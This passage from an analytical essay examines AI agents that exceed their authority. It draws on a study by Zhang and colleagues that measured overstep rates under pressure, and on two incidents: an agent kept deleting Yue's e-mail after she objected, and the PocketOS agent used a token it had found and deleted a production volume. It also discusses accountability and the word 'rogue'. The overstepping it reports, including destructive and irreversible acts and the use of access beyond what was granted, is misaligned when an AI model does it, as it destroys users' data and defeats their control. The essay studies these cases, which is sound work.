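The overall figures for reasoning effort are nearly equal, but the models differed. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less (13.9 per cent, down from 17.0) and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (19.6 per cent, up from 16.2). The difference between harmful and harmless acts could easily be due to chance. The difference between malicious and ordinary pressures probably isn't, which suggests that defending agents against attackers would leave much of the problem unsolved. One of the ordinary pressures is a large amount of material that crowds out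 a limit the user set earlier, which is what Yue thinks happened to her.

In 1,216 of the 1,315 runs that went wrong, or 92 per cent, the agent had asked the user nothing before its first forbidden act. This adds to the evidence that asking helps, but Zhang and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. Their simulated user also never got tired and always refused forbidden proposals, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

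The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. In 24.3 per cent of these sets of three, the agent overstepped at least once. If every run had carried an independent risk of 19.2 per cent, the figure would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.192)^3 \approx 0.47$$

or 47 per cent. So the oversteps were concentrated in particular situations, and an agent that behaved well in one situation tended to do so again. This helps to explain why Yue's weeks of testing misled her. They were decent evidence about small inboxes, but they never filled the context window.

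Zhang and colleagues write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. That goes further than their evidence, because they built the tasks around known failures and put pressure on the agent in every one. The rate in everyday use could be much lower. But they counted only the acts on each list, and each run had a five-minute deadline, so they would have missed anything that goes wrong over days.

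Authority can be hard to judge even with a list. In one task, the user asked an agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent, and the agent also included the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human reviewer thought this exceeded the instruction, while the AI model that judged the runs did not. Their disagreement resembles the one over Dana's lunch, though they agreed in 97 of the 100 runs they both judged.

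### Serving a goal without carrying out a will

Each incident includes several acts, and they don't all have the same standing.

| What the agent did | Did it serve the principal's goal? | Was it within authority? | Could anyone have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Yue's inbox to find things to clear | Yes | Yes | Yue, but she had no reason to |
| Began deleting | Perhaps, if the messages were junk | No | Yue, if the agent had asked first |
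| Kept deleting after she objected | Perhaps | No | Yue, but only once she reached the Mac mini |
| Worked on PocketOS's credential problem | Yes | Yes | Crane, but he had no reason to |
| Used the token it had found | Only as the agent saw it | No | Crane, by keeping it elsewhere |
| Deleted the volume | No | No | Railway, by delaying the deletion |

Yue wanted a tidier inbox, and the agent was tidying it. One of its commands even spared messages on a list of things to keep. If every message it deleted had been junk, the case would resemble the one Zhang and colleagues begin with, in which a user called Emily asks for suggestions and discovers that her agent has already deleted some promotions. Emily has lost nothing she wanted, but the agent still made a decision that she had kept for herself.

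Or suppose a man asks his lawyer to draft a letter of resignation and hold it until he calls. The lawyer knows the man has made up his mind and sends the letter on Tuesday, a day before the man was going to call. The lawyer has served his goal and correctly predicted his decision, but the man also wanted to make the final decision himself. He hadn't decided to resign on Tuesday, and it would be misleading to tell his colleagues that he had.

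Yue's instruction worked in the same way. When Jonas asked for a trip under 900 euros, he left the choice of flight open, so the AI agent could fill in his plan by choosing one. But Yue's plan already settled who would decide on deletions, so the agent contradicted it when it started deleting. On the proxy theories, an act outside the power someone has granted isn't the principal's, and these deletions were clearly outside the power Yue had granted. She didn't accept them afterward either, since she objected within minutes.

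If the agent is merely an instrument, then Yue deleted her own e-mail unintentionally, even though she had told the agent not to. This is less absurd than it sounds, since a person can also delete her e-mail by accidentally leaning on her keyboard. But Yue's agent searched for old messages, spared some of them and continued over her protests. The more selecting the agent did, the less Yue's instruction explains which messages disappeared, and the weaker the case for saying that she deleted them.

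The PocketOS deletion didn't serve Crane's goal, although the agent treated it as a step towards fixing the credentials. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If the guess had been right, the case would be closer, because replacing a test volume might be incidental to repairing a test system, as hiring a van was to buying Ruth's oven. The token would still be a problem, because finding it didn't give the agent permission to use it. Similarly, a plumber who is asked to mend a tap and finds a car key in a kitchen drawer isn't entitled to take the car to fetch a part.

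### Answering for someone else's deletion

On the Saturday after the deletion, people came to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. If the argument so far is right, he hadn't deleted anything, but he still had to answer to his customers for the deletion.

Whether or not Crane was the author of the deletion, he owed them an answer because he had promised to look after their data, and because he had set an agent to work, for his own company's benefit, where it could reach that data. As with Miriam and the leaked draft, being answerable doesn't require fault. Crane controlled the decision to use the agent and the conditions under which it worked, so he can explain, apologise for or defend those decisions without pretending that he also decided to delete the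 data.

How much blame Crane deserves is a separate question. He had used a leading model and given it explicit rules, and he says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Railway knew what its tokens could do but didn't know that this one was in a file an agent could reach. With knowledge split this way, the case fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires one person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its effects. Crane can still owe his customers an explanation, and Railway and Cursor can still owe him one, even though the condition isn't met.

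Yue's position is simpler because she installed the agent, used it and was the main victim. She called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. She can reasonably take the blame for that without confessing to the deletions. If one of the lost messages had been from a job applicant, she would owe the applicant an apology for trusting the agent with the inbox.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

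Many reports called the PocketOS agent "rogue", including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The most prominent objection to this language comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. He answered that he would keep resisting the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own", according to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026). He said companies had announced that agents broke loose, but in many cases the audit trails showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared agents to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

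Others share his worry about excuses. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, raised Yue's case at a conference in Barcelona. She used "accountability laundering" to describe companies blaming their failures on the algorithm. Crane had more reason than most to blame the agent, yet he insists his story isn't about "one bad agent" and directs most of his anger at Cursor and Railway. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, observes that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access, which people had given it.

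The case for the word is that it distinguishes these agents from one that hacks a website because someone told it to. Nobody told Yue's agent or Crane's to delete anything. Abdelwahab writes that the PocketOS agent "wasn't told to delete a database" and had come to see deletion as a reasonable step towards something else. Ferguson's description of the audit trails may be accurate for the incidents he had in mind, but it doesn't fit these two. A warning that agents only do what people tell them would also have been bad advice for Yue.

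Treating an agent as a tool doesn't always make it easier to hold someone liable, either. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm, testifying to the Senate, agreed that agents' actions aren't independent of their creators. But the main federal hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If no person intended the access, calling the agent a tool doesn't satisfy that requirement. Ferguson's agency has broader powers over consumer protection, and in the week after his speech it reportedly began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. Brinsa notes that Ferguson's view is not yet law, and Ferguson himself has been cautious about how far it extends. In 2024 he objected when the FTC penalised the maker of an AI writing tool merely because customers could use it to write fake reviews.

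"Rogue" suggests both that nobody authorised what the agent did and that the agent had turned against its principal for its own purposes. The evidence from both incidents supports only the first claim, because each agent seems to have been pursuing some version of the task it had. "Unauthorised" would be more accurate, and it wouldn't excuse anyone. Ferguson's own comparison to a hammer allows for this. If the head flies off and breaks a window, the carpenter hasn't thrown it, but he may still have to pay for the window, and so may a manufacturer that knew the heads came loose.
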